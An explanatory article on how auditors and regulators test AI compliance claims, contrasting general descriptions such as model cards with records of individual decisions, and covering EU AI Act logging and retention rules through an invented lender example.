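# Auditing AI systems for regulators: general descriptions and records of individual decisions

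## Descriptions, records and compliance claims

An audit of an AI system for a regulator uses evidence to check whether the organisation that builds or uses the system meets the requirements that apply to it. Most of the method comes from financial auditing, where accountants have long had to decide how far to trust a company's description of its own procedures. An organisation can usually provide both a description of how the system behaves in general and records of what it did with a particular applicant, patient or social media post. Recital 71 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for both, in the form of technical documentation and automatic logs of events. The two support different conclusions, so an audit goes wrong if it uses one in place of the other.

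### Claims and the people who test them

A compliance claim is a statement by the audited organisation that its system, or its use of a system, meets a stated requirement. The audited organisation may have built the system or may only use it. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

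A claim has to be definite before anyone can test it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets out how to examine compliance in *AT Section 601*. Under this standard, the accountant should obtain the claim in writing and refuse one as subjective as "very effective", because competent people applying the same criteria would not ordinarily reach similar conclusions about it. A usable claim names the requirement and the date or period it covers.

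Take a lender, invented for the purpose of illustration. In one quarter it receives 40,000 loan applications, scores them with a model and refuses 12,000. Midway through the quarter it replaces one version of the model with another. It makes three claims about the quarter:

- Claim A: each refusal notice gives the main reasons actually used.
- Claim B: a person reviews each of the 2,400 refusals close to the cut-off before the lender sends it.
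- Claim C: no group's approval rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's.

Several kinds of people might test these descriptions, records and compliance claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation. Internal auditors belong to it. External auditors are independent but work for it under a contract, which typically sets the audit's scope. Third-party auditors have no such contract, and include regulators, journalists and non-profits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms differently. It counts a government inspection as an external audit, and counts outside contractors as internal if robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are missing. A court can also appoint an expert to answer its questions, as a Vienna court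 did in a dispute over a Dun & Bradstreet credit assessment. The international assurance standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), does not treat testimony in legal proceedings as an assurance engagement. The PCAOB states that a hired accountant's compliance report is not a legal determination, though lawyers may find it useful in making one.

Audits also differ in who does the measuring. For claim C, the lender could calculate the approval rates and the auditor check its work, or the auditor could calculate them from the records. According to Lam and colleagues, having the auditor measure directly guards better against rubber-stamping, but an auditor who has run the test lacks some of the independence needed to judge it.

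### General descriptions and decision records

A general description is any account of how a system behaves overall. One example is the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, which under the European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's intended purpose, provider and version. Another is a model card, a document that accompanies a model and, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), sets out its intended use, performance across groups and known limitations. A third is the invented lender's written policy on reviewing refusals.

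A policy is a rule, while a model card mostly reports what its developer measured. *Policy Cards* (2025) calls model cards and similar documents "largely descriptive" because they cover how a system was trained or tested, not how it must behave in use. A lender's model card that reports approval rates from last year's test data does not commit the lender to anything this quarter, though it may still be a good guide to where problems are likely.

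A decision record covers one use of the system. It stores the input, the version that ran, the output and what people did with the output. When the lender refuses an application, the record contains the application data, the model version, the score and cut-off, the reasons given in the notice and, if the score was close to the cut-off, the reviewer's entry. A hiring tool's score for one CV, kept with the CV and the recruiter's decision, is also a decision record.

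Organisations assemble these records from logs, which are automatically written series of events, but many logs contain too little detail. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts logs that show only that a decision occurred, and in which system, with records of the data available, the model version, the computed features, the thresholds and the outcome. An auditor could use the less detailed logs to count the lender's refusals but not to test claim A.

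### What one case can settle

Claims A and B are universal claims. They have the form "R(x) holds for every x in P", where P is the population, meaning all the decisions that the claim covers, and R(x) means "decision x meets the requirement". A policy with the same content repeats the claim and adds no evidence for it. For example, a rule that a person reviews every refusal close to the cut-off can be in force throughout a quarter in which nobody reviews any.

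The policy can supply the audit criterion, which is the requirement stated specifically enough that the lender either meets it or doesn't. Lam and colleagues define criteria as verifiable or observable conditions on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion. Claim B does not yet meet that definition, because it doesn't specify how many points from the cut-off count as "close" or whether opening the file counts as a review. Both have to be settled from the lender's own documents, and the auditor then holds the lender to those definitions.

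EU rules for the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines make this an explicit step. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and benchmarks before testing starts, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on it. An organisation that sets its own benchmarks can set easy ones. The regulation's remedy is a conclusion of "positive with comments", in which the auditor passes the platform but remarks on the benchmark, and this seems weak protection against a lax one.

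One record can refute a universal claim. Suppose a notice gives "short credit history" as the main reason, but an accurate record shows that the applicant's debts drove the score. Claim A as worded is then false, whatever the other 11,999 notices contain. A correct notice establishes only that one notice was correct. A similar asymmetry appears in auditing standards. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control (auditors' term for a safeguard) is not working than to conclude that it is.

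An auditor can calculate how strongly a large random sample of records supports the claim. If one notice in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no wrong notices only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), compared with about 74% if one in a hundred were wrong. So 30 correct notices are strong evidence against the higher error rate but very weak evidence against the lower. The calculation depends on the sample being random. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who picks files because they look unusual or risky cannot project the results to the whole population. Files that the lender picked would be an even worse basis for projection.

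A deviation is a checked case in which the requirement was not met or cannot be shown to have been met. Read strictly, a claim about "each" notice is false if there is a single proven breach. Auditors often ask only whether the safeguard works well enough, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if some deviations occur. The lender's review procedure may therefore be effective in the same quarter for which claim B, as the lender wrote it, is false.

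Claim C differs in logical form because it compares proportions. It concerns the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the most favoured group's. No single record can refute the claim, since one refused applicant is consistent with any approval rate below 100%. If the most favoured group's approval rate were 75%, the claim would fail once another group's rate fell below 60%, but an auditor could detect that only from the whole set of records or a fair sample of them.

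The effect of incomplete evidence depends on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis serves as a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden. A missing review entry may change nothing if the law presumes that the lender complies, but it counts against a lender that has to show compliance. The definition of a deviation above assumes that the lender has to show compliance. An audit cannot provide certainty under either presumption because, according to the PCAOB, auditors sample, they exercise judgement, and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

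### What a description is good for

Descriptions are still more than a formality. The text of Article 11 of the AI Act from before the 2026 amendments, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires providers to write the documentation so as to "demonstrate" that a high-risk system complies. A document can reasonably be expected to do this for design requirements, and some faults are visible only there. For example, if the developer built the lender's model for credit cards and the lender uses it for mortgages, every decision record may be in order, and only the statement of intended purpose will reveal the problem.

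An auditor can also use descriptions to work out which records should exist. The lender's policy implies 2,400 review entries, and without the policy nobody would know if one was missing. The lender's version history implies that records from the second half of the quarter should carry a new version number. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and any issues they met. An auditor can compare each of those entries with the decision records. If the model card lists poor performance on short credit histories as a limitation, the auditor should include some applicants with short histories in the cases checked.

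Still, a description needs checking like any other statement by an interested party. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports earlier research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and actual performance in independent deployments. Readers often cannot find such a gap themselves. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) points out that adopters with little or no information about training data cannot independently verify what a system card claims. Accurate descriptions also go out of date, as the lender's change of version shows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that even an auditor's correct conclusion about the most capable AI systems may become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

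### Design tests and operating tests

Auditors test both the design and the operation of a safeguard, or control. In a design test, as the PCAOB defines it, the auditor determines whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. In an operating test, the auditor determines whether the control does operate as prescribed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

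Claim B could fail either test. If the lender's software sends refusal notices at midnight and the reviewers see the files the next morning, the design is wrong, because even diligent reviewers can't check a file before its notice goes out. If the software holds the notices back but overworked reviewers approve them unread in the last fortnight of the quarter, the design is sound but the operation is not. Lam and colleagues make the same distinction in their criteria for New York City's law on automated hiring tools. One criterion requires the organisation to have clearly defined the duties of whoever is accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes between groups, and another requires evidence that this party has carried them out. A committee's charter can satisfy the first criterion, but it doesn't show whether the duties were carried out.

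Auditors can use a single case to test the design of a control. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final records, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning the staff along the way. The PCAOB regards this as ordinarily sufficient for judging a control's design. It might also be sufficient for judging the control's operation, depending on the risk, but testing more extensively or over a longer period gives more evidence.

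Software needs operating tests too, but how much testing it needs depends on what it does. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person, provided the organisation's general IT controls are effective. A program applies a fixed rule, such as "hold every refusal within so many points of the cut-off", the same way every time, so a few cases on either side of the line give good evidence that it works, as long as nobody altered the rule. Claim A needs more testing because the right reasons depend on each applicant's data, and one correct notice is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Results for one model version also do not carry over to another, so the lender's auditor has two periods to test.

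### How strong the evidence is

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest:

| Procedure | For claim B at the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking (inquiry) | Ask the head of lending whether reviews happen | Staff may describe the policy instead of the practice |
| Observing | Sit with the reviewers for an afternoon | Covers only that afternoon, and people may work differently when watched |
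| Inspecting documents | Read the review entries and their times | Depends on where the records came from and who could change them |
| Performing the step again | Review the same application independently | Needs the original file and the rules then in force |

Auditors can never conclude that a control is effective just by asking people about it. By this ranking, evidence such as charters, policies and testimony from the people responsible, which Lam and colleagues would accept for their governance criteria, is weak support for the criterion that those people did their duties. But their procedure also includes a verification stage, in which the auditor may examine official communication logs or watch the organisation repeat a calculation.

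The ranking includes the word "ordinarily" because the best procedure depends on the claim. An auditor who reviews a refused application afresh learns whether the refusal was defensible, but not whether the lender's reviewer opened the file before the notice went out. The recorded times are better evidence of that, if they are genuine. To check the model's score, however, the auditor can run the recorded version on the recorded input and see whether it produces the same score. This is much more likely to expose a false record than reading the file.

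## What auditors and regulators can ask for

To read files and re-run decisions, auditors need the right material from the audited organisation. They list this material in a written evidence request, and its wording largely determines what the organisation sends. The invented lender can fully answer the request "explain how you review borderline refusals" by sending its policy. If the auditor instead requests the review entry for each refusal close to the cut-off, with the time the reviewer opened the file and the time the notice went out, the lender has to produce 2,400 entries or admit that some are missing.

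### Writing an evidence request

EU law contains a usable template for information requests, although it applies to a different kind of audit. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, covers requests to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A private auditor would cite a contract instead of a statute and could not impose fines, but the request could otherwise follow the same format. The stated purpose should name the claim being tested, so that the lender can see why the auditor needs each item and object to any that seems unnecessary.

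For the lender's three claims, the list might look like this:

| Claim | General descriptions | Records |
|---|---|---|
| A: notices give the main reasons actually used | Method for choosing the reasons; documentation for both model versions | For each selected refusal: application data, model version, score, cut-off, calculated reasons and a copy of the notice |
| B: a person reviews refusals close to the cut-off | Review procedure; definition of "close"; reviewers' authority to overturn the model | For each of the 2,400 refusals: reviewer, time of opening, decision, and time the notice went out |
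| C: no group's approval rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's | Definitions of the groups; method of calculation; earlier test reports | Outcome of every application in the quarter, with the group data used in the calculation |

Before requesting any of this, the auditor should ask the lender to stop deleting records from the quarter and to supply a list of all 40,000 applications, with their dates, model versions and outcomes. The auditor can then choose cases from the list instead of accepting files that the lender picked.

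Some items are hard to sort. A bias test report is full of numbers, but it is a general description because it summarises many results. A reviewer's training certificate records an event, but not a decision about an applicant. It helps to ask whether someone could trace the item to one application. If not, the item can't show what happened to any particular application, however detailed it is.

Logs can fail this test too. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit product that automated identity checks with AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents' tool use was logged, but internal auditors found that nobody could trace the logs to the corresponding cases. An auditor who asked for "all logs" would have received a lot of data but tested very little. Auditors should request records by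 case number and watch the staff retrieve one or two. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems concerned, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the material.

### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for descriptions and logs of high-risk systems. These systems include tools for hiring and for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, both listed in Annex III, and certain AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

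The description is the technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV. It covers the system's purpose and version, how the system interacts with other hardware and software, how the provider tested it and what human oversight it needs. The "test logs" mentioned in Annex IV come from the provider's own testing and contain no decisions about real applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the Annex IV elements in a simplified form, so auditors may get less detailed descriptions from these providers.

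The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. Minimum contents are listed only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring, so a log showing that the lender's model ran normally might satisfy Article 12 without containing the score or reasons that an auditor needs for claim A, although draft standards on logging may narrow the gap. The auditor should therefore request both the Article 12 logs and any other records of the decision.

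The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control. If the lender rents its model from a software company, the software company may hold the scores while the lender holds the notices and review entries. The auditor then needs material from both, linked by application number.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, which contains the documentation, logging and retention rules. The authorities' general enforcement powers are in another chapter and have applied since August 2026. Until the later dates, an auditor who wants decision records has to rely on other laws, such as data protection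 or financial regulation, or on a contract.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. According to the amending regulation's recitals, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So an auditor may need the lender's version history, which is a description, to work out whether the lender had a legal duty to keep logs.

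### How authorities can obtain them

Once the high-risk rules apply, a national authority can make a "reasoned request" to a provider. Under *Article 21*, as reproduced on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must then supply the information and documentation needed to show that the system complies. A separate paragraph requires the provider to give access to the automatic logs under its control. A provider could answer a request for "documentation" without opening its logs, so an authority that wants both should request both explicitly.

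Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, are also entitled under the European Commission's *Article 74* to full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, including by remote access. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 74 does not mention logs. For a deployer's logs, the authority can rely on the duty to cooperate in the European Commission's *Article 26* and on the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which lets authorities demand relevant documents and data and inspect premises. Article 74 extends that law to every operator under the AI Act, including deployers. For a regulated bank, the authority is normally its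 financial supervisor.

The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office's powers come closest to what an auditor of decision records would want. Under the new Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, seal them during an inspection and ask staff for explanations. They can also order a company to keep data and documents they consider necessary.

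The AI Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but if it does, the answer must be correct and not misleading. If the company does not comply with a formal decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover.

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request material through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can request any information or documentation "created or maintained" under the Act. That wording seems broad enough to include logs, which would matter to an equality body investigating something like claim C.

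A hired auditor has none of these powers, so the contract needs to give the auditor access to records as well as documents, including records that suppliers hold.

### Ten years of documentation, six months of logs

*Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a provider to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to documents about the provider's quality management, certification and declaration of conformity, but the article does not list logs among the documents to be kept.

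Articles 19 and 26(6) instead require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Guides to the Act often get this exception wrong. Article 19 allows other laws, particularly data protection law, to shorten the six-month minimum as well as lengthen it, but according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they can only lengthen it. The same page still gives the superseded start date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's summary of Article 26 omits the exception, though the full text beneath it is correct.

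Suppose an employer starts using a CV-screening tool on 1 March 2028, the day it goes on the market, and rejects an applicant on 1 June 2029. If the employer has to keep each log entry for only six months from its date, it may delete the log of the rejection on 1 December 2029. If the applicant complains in January 2030, that log may already be gone, even though the provider must keep the description of the tool for another eight years.

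An audit can also start after the relevant logs have been deleted. If the lender's quarter ran from January to March and the lender kept logs for only six months, an auditor who arrived on 1 September could find no logs from before March. The lender changed models in mid-February, so every log from the older version could be gone even though its documentation was intact.

An organisation that deletes everything after six months may be breaking the Act, because six months is only the minimum and the main requirement is a period appropriate to the system's purpose. For a credit or hiring system, where people may take months to suspect that something went wrong, an auditor can reasonably argue that the appropriate period is longer. The organisation could argue that six months is enough, because the Act doesn't define "appropriate" or tie the period to the time limit for complaints.

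Financial institutions are a partial exception. If EU financial services law regulates their internal governance, they must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. The auditor then has to look up the retention period in the relevant financial rules instead of assuming six months.

US credit law sets a retention period for each application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The usual period for business credit is 12 months. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the material until the matter ends. These requirements are much better for testing claim A, although Regulation B does not expressly require the lender to preserve a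 working copy of the model. The 25-month period can also be too short, because an applicant generally has five years to sue under the Act.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for three years, and California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

| Rule | Material | Period |
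|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider's technical documentation | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs | Appropriate to the purpose; at least 6 months unless other law provides otherwise |
| US Regulation B | Consumer credit application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months after notifying the applicant |
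| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business communications | 3 years |
| California employment regulations | Data from automated decision systems | 4 years |

### What regulators request in practice

Regulators' published requests are mostly for descriptions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists about 90 items for organisations to provide before its auditors visit. The list, called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index*, includes organisational charts, privacy policies, job descriptions, risk registers, contracts and the results of accuracy and bias tests. Some items are records of events, such as logs of data breaches, changes and consents, but none is a record of an individual AI decision.

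The list covers only the stage before the visit, so the ICO's auditors may still examine individual cases later. But an organisation that prepared only the listed items would have no decision records ready. Two of the items would still help an auditor of the lender. Reports from tests of human review could show whether reviewers notice the model's mistakes, though not whether anyone reviewed a particular application. The log of destroyed data could show whether the lender had already deleted files the auditor wanted.

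US insurance regulators have taken a similar approach. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and twelve states signed up to pilot it in 2026. The tool has four parts, in which an insurer reports how much it uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems and the data they rely on. These counts and descriptions can help an examiner decide which system deserves attention, but the examiner needs the files on individual claims to test a statement such as "a person reviews every denied claim". State examiners already inspect such files in ordinary examinations of insurers' conduct.

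Bank supervisors have long focused on the model file, which contains a model's development documents, validation reports and known limitations. For 15 years the main US guidance was SR 11-7. According to Guda and colleagues, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must govern those systems through their general risk management instead. SR 26-2 would still cover a conventional scoring model like the invented lender's if a bank used it. If the bank replaced that model with an AI agent, an examiner might not find the usual model file, but the bank would still need to keep the application records that Regulation B requires.

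Brokers' regulators come closer to asking for records of individual decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports the views of a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers. The panel found no AI-specific retention rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission or from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. This is a conventional reading of the rules, although a technology firm assembled the panel and vendors benefit when firms keep more records. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. The suggestion is not a new rule, but these records would include most of what an examiner would need to reconstruct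 a single chatbot answer.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly require descriptions. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of what providers must document, which starts with a general description of the model and the tasks it is meant to perform. This is understandable, because a language model's developer may not know that a lender uses it to summarise loan applications, and may have no record of what the lender did with the summaries.

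The Commission can also request, under Article 91, any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance, which could include records of actual use. Under Article 92, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The article's text on ai-act-law.eu allows an evaluation when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

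The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators, so that the provider cannot see what they are testing.

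Such an evaluation produces new evidence about the model, often better than the provider's description, but it can't replace a missing record. If evaluators find that a model gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of tests, they still don't know what it told a particular patient last March. They would need the conversation itself, from the model's provider or the company that built a product on the model.

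California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also relies mostly on descriptions. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An incident report is closer to a record because it concerns a particular event, although the developer still writes it. If a developer removes sensitive passages from its published documents, it must keep the full versions for five years.

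### Personal data, trade secrets and cost

Organisations have three main reasons for resisting requests for decision records, and they don't all apply equally to every kind of record.

Privacy is the most serious concern. A lender's files contain incomes, debts and addresses, and a chatbot's logs may contain confessions or medical questions. The people involved rarely expected an auditor to read them. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit what personal data they use and how long they keep it, so they cannot lawfully keep everything in case of an audit. Article 78 of the AI Act also limits the authorities, who may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still gives data protection authorities access to the personal data they need for their work.

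An auditor can often reduce the intrusion without losing much evidence. For claim A, a sample of notices may be enough, and the lender can replace names and account numbers with codes while keeping the key. The auditor can then check a few codes against the original files at the lender's office to confirm that the copies belong to real applicants. This pseudonymised data is still personal data, because the lender can reverse the codes, and a rare combination of job, income and postcode may identify someone even without the key. If copying is too risky, the auditor can inspect the records on site and take away only notes.

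Claim C is harder because the calculation may require data on ethnicity, health or another specially protected characteristic. A new Article 4a in the amended AI Act lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Among other conditions, no other party may receive or access the data, and the organisation must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor who wants to recalculate the lender's approval rates may therefore be unable to use data that the lender processed under Article 4a, and it is unclear whether "other parties" includes a regulator. The lender could run the auditor's calculation on its own computers while the auditor watches, but the auditor would then have to trust more of the lender's work.

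A US copyright case tested several of these safeguards on a much larger scale. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted to examine ChatGPT conversations, partly to see how often the system reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. That requirement stopped applying to new conversations in September.

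The two sides then disagreed about how much OpenAI should hand over from a sample of 20 million conversations, out of the tens of billions it had kept. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size, but wanted to search it and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She said the size of the sample, the removal of those details and the court's existing confidentiality order would protect users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, rejecting the argument that she had to choose the least intrusive option.

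The reason for producing the whole sample applies to audits as well. Wang considered even conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' articles potentially relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. An auditor who received only the lender's faulty notices could prove that errors happened, but could not estimate how often. The case is still weak support for broad regulatory requests. It concerned evidence in a private lawsuit, which must be relevant and proportionate to the dispute, while a regulator under the AI Act must meet the stricter standard of necessity. Removing names from conversations also protects people less than removing them from loan files, because users often describe themselves in the text.

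Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding source code or model weights than for withholding decision records. One applicant's data, score and reasons reveal little about how the lender's model works. Thousands of records could reveal much more, and a competitor might use them to train an imitation, but disclosing them only to the authority avoids most of this risk. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice left it to the authority or court to weigh a claimed trade secret, so the company could not simply refuse to hand it over. In Commission proceedings against a provider of general-purpose models, the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation allows the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted case file, but they must not pass on what they learn, even to the provider.

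The cost of storage depends on the system. If each of the lender's applications took up 100 kilobytes, which is generous for a set of figures and a short letter, the quarter's 40,000 records would fill 4 gigabytes and 25 months of records would fill about 33 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the expense comes from linking the logs to cases, controlling who can read them and retrieving them on request. For a system that analyses continuous video, storage itself can be a serious burden. Article 12 makes some allowance for this in remote biometric identification, where the minimum log includes the input data only for searches that produced a match. This saves space and protects the privacy of passers-by, but an auditor may then have no images to check whether the system missed someone it should have recognised.

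## What a record of one decision must contain

A decision record contains enough for an audit if someone outside the organisation can reconstruct the decision from it. It must include what information the system had, how the system turned that information into an output, and what the staff then did.

### One complete record

The invented lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and other software converts the estimate into a score out of 1,000. The lender refuses applications that score below 920. It counts scores of 910 to 919 as close to the cut-off, and 2,400 of its refusals fall in that range. One of those refusals is the example here.

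| Field | Record of application 20417 | Audit question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Online form, 3 March 2026, 10:02:11. Loan of 8,000 over 36 months; monthly income 3,000; monthly debt repayments 900 | Did the system use what the applicant submitted? |
| Data fetched from elsewhere | Credit bureau report 88213, received 10:02:14. Monthly debt repayments 1,260; one missed payment in the past year | Did a wrong figure come from the applicant, the lender or the bureau? |
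| Model version and settings | Scoring model 2.1; data preparation code 5.3, set to prefer the bureau's figures. Repayments ÷ income = 42% | Did the version that the lender had approved make this decision? |
| Raw output | Probability of default: 0.086 | Did the model itself rate the applicant as risky? |
| Later processing | 1,000 × (1 − 0.086) = 914. Calculated main reasons: high repayments relative to income; recent missed payment | Did the software convert the output correctly, and which reasons did it find? |
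| Rules and thresholds | Cut-off 920; review required from 910 to 919; no other rule applied | Why did this score lead to a refusal? |
| What a person saw and did | Reviewer R17 opened the file at 14:20:05; screen showed form, bureau report, score and reasons; upheld refusal at 14:26:40 | Did a person review the refusal before it went out? |
| Final action | Refusal notice emailed at 16:00:00, giving both calculated reasons; copy stored | What did the applicant actually receive? |
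| Times and identifiers | Application number on every entry; all times in UTC from synchronised clocks | Which entries belong together, and in what order did the events happen? |

The input "as received" is the data before any software has cleaned it. Suppose the form asks for annual income and the software reads the answer as monthly. If the lender keeps only the cleaned figure, that figure will be consistent with the score and nobody will notice the mistake. The record also has to distinguish a blank from a zero, because an applicant who skipped the question about debts hasn't claimed to have none.

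The lender needs its own copy of the bureau's report because the bureau keeps updating its files. An auditor who ordered a new report in September couldn't tell from it what the lender received in March. In the sample record, the applicant's own figure for repayments would have given a ratio of 30% instead of 42%. The record shows this disagreement but not which figure was right.

A product name is too vague to identify the model, so the record needs the model's version. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* says a record of a machine-learning decision must also include the version of the code that prepares the data, because that code can change the result while the model stays the same. The record needs the threshold too. In the paper's example, a payment receives a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and later proves fraudulent. Investigators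 need both numbers to examine whether the model scored the payment wrongly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment. The lender should store the threshold itself, since a link to a settings page will lead only to the current value.

Organisations often apply fixed rules after the model has run, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. An auditor who sees only the final result may blame the model for a refusal that one of these rules caused. The lender's software could make the same mistake when it writes the notice. Claim A, that each notice gives the main reasons actually used, would then be false.

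The entry for the reviewer records what the screen showed, because a reviewer who saw only the word "refuse" had nothing to review. The entry still can't show that R17 spent those six and a half minutes reading. For the final action, the lender needs a copy of the notice it sent, because the template might differ from that letter. If a manager later reverses the refusal, the lender should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged.

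Claim B, that a person reviews each close refusal before it goes out, depends on whether the review came before the notice, and separate systems may record the two events. If the review system's clock ran two hours slow, the system would record a 17:30 review as 15:30, before the notice went out at 16:00.

### A thin record

Many logs would contain only this about the same decision: "3 March 2026, 16:00; applicant 20417; refused."

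This record is useless for checking claim A because it contains neither the calculated reasons nor the notice. It is also useless for checking claim B because, without the score, the auditor can't even tell that this refusal was one of the 2,400 that needed a review.

The thin record is more useful for claim C, that no group's approval rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. If the lender has equally thin records of its approvals and can link applicant numbers to groups, the auditor can calculate every approval rate, but couldn't explain a low one from these records. The auditor could compare the two model versions by date, but that would fail if the lender ran both at once during the changeover.

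### The AI Act's only minimum list

The AI Act's minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in the text of Article 12(3), amount to four items.

Suppose a police camera matches a passer-by to someone on a watchlist, and officers stop her by mistake. The minimum log would contain the start and end times of the system's use, the watchlist, her image and the identities of the people who verified the match (Article 14(5) generally requires two). It could omit the software version, the similarity score, the threshold for a match, what the verifiers saw and what the officers did. An auditor could find out whom to interview but couldn't tell from the log whether the threshold was too low or the verifiers were careless.

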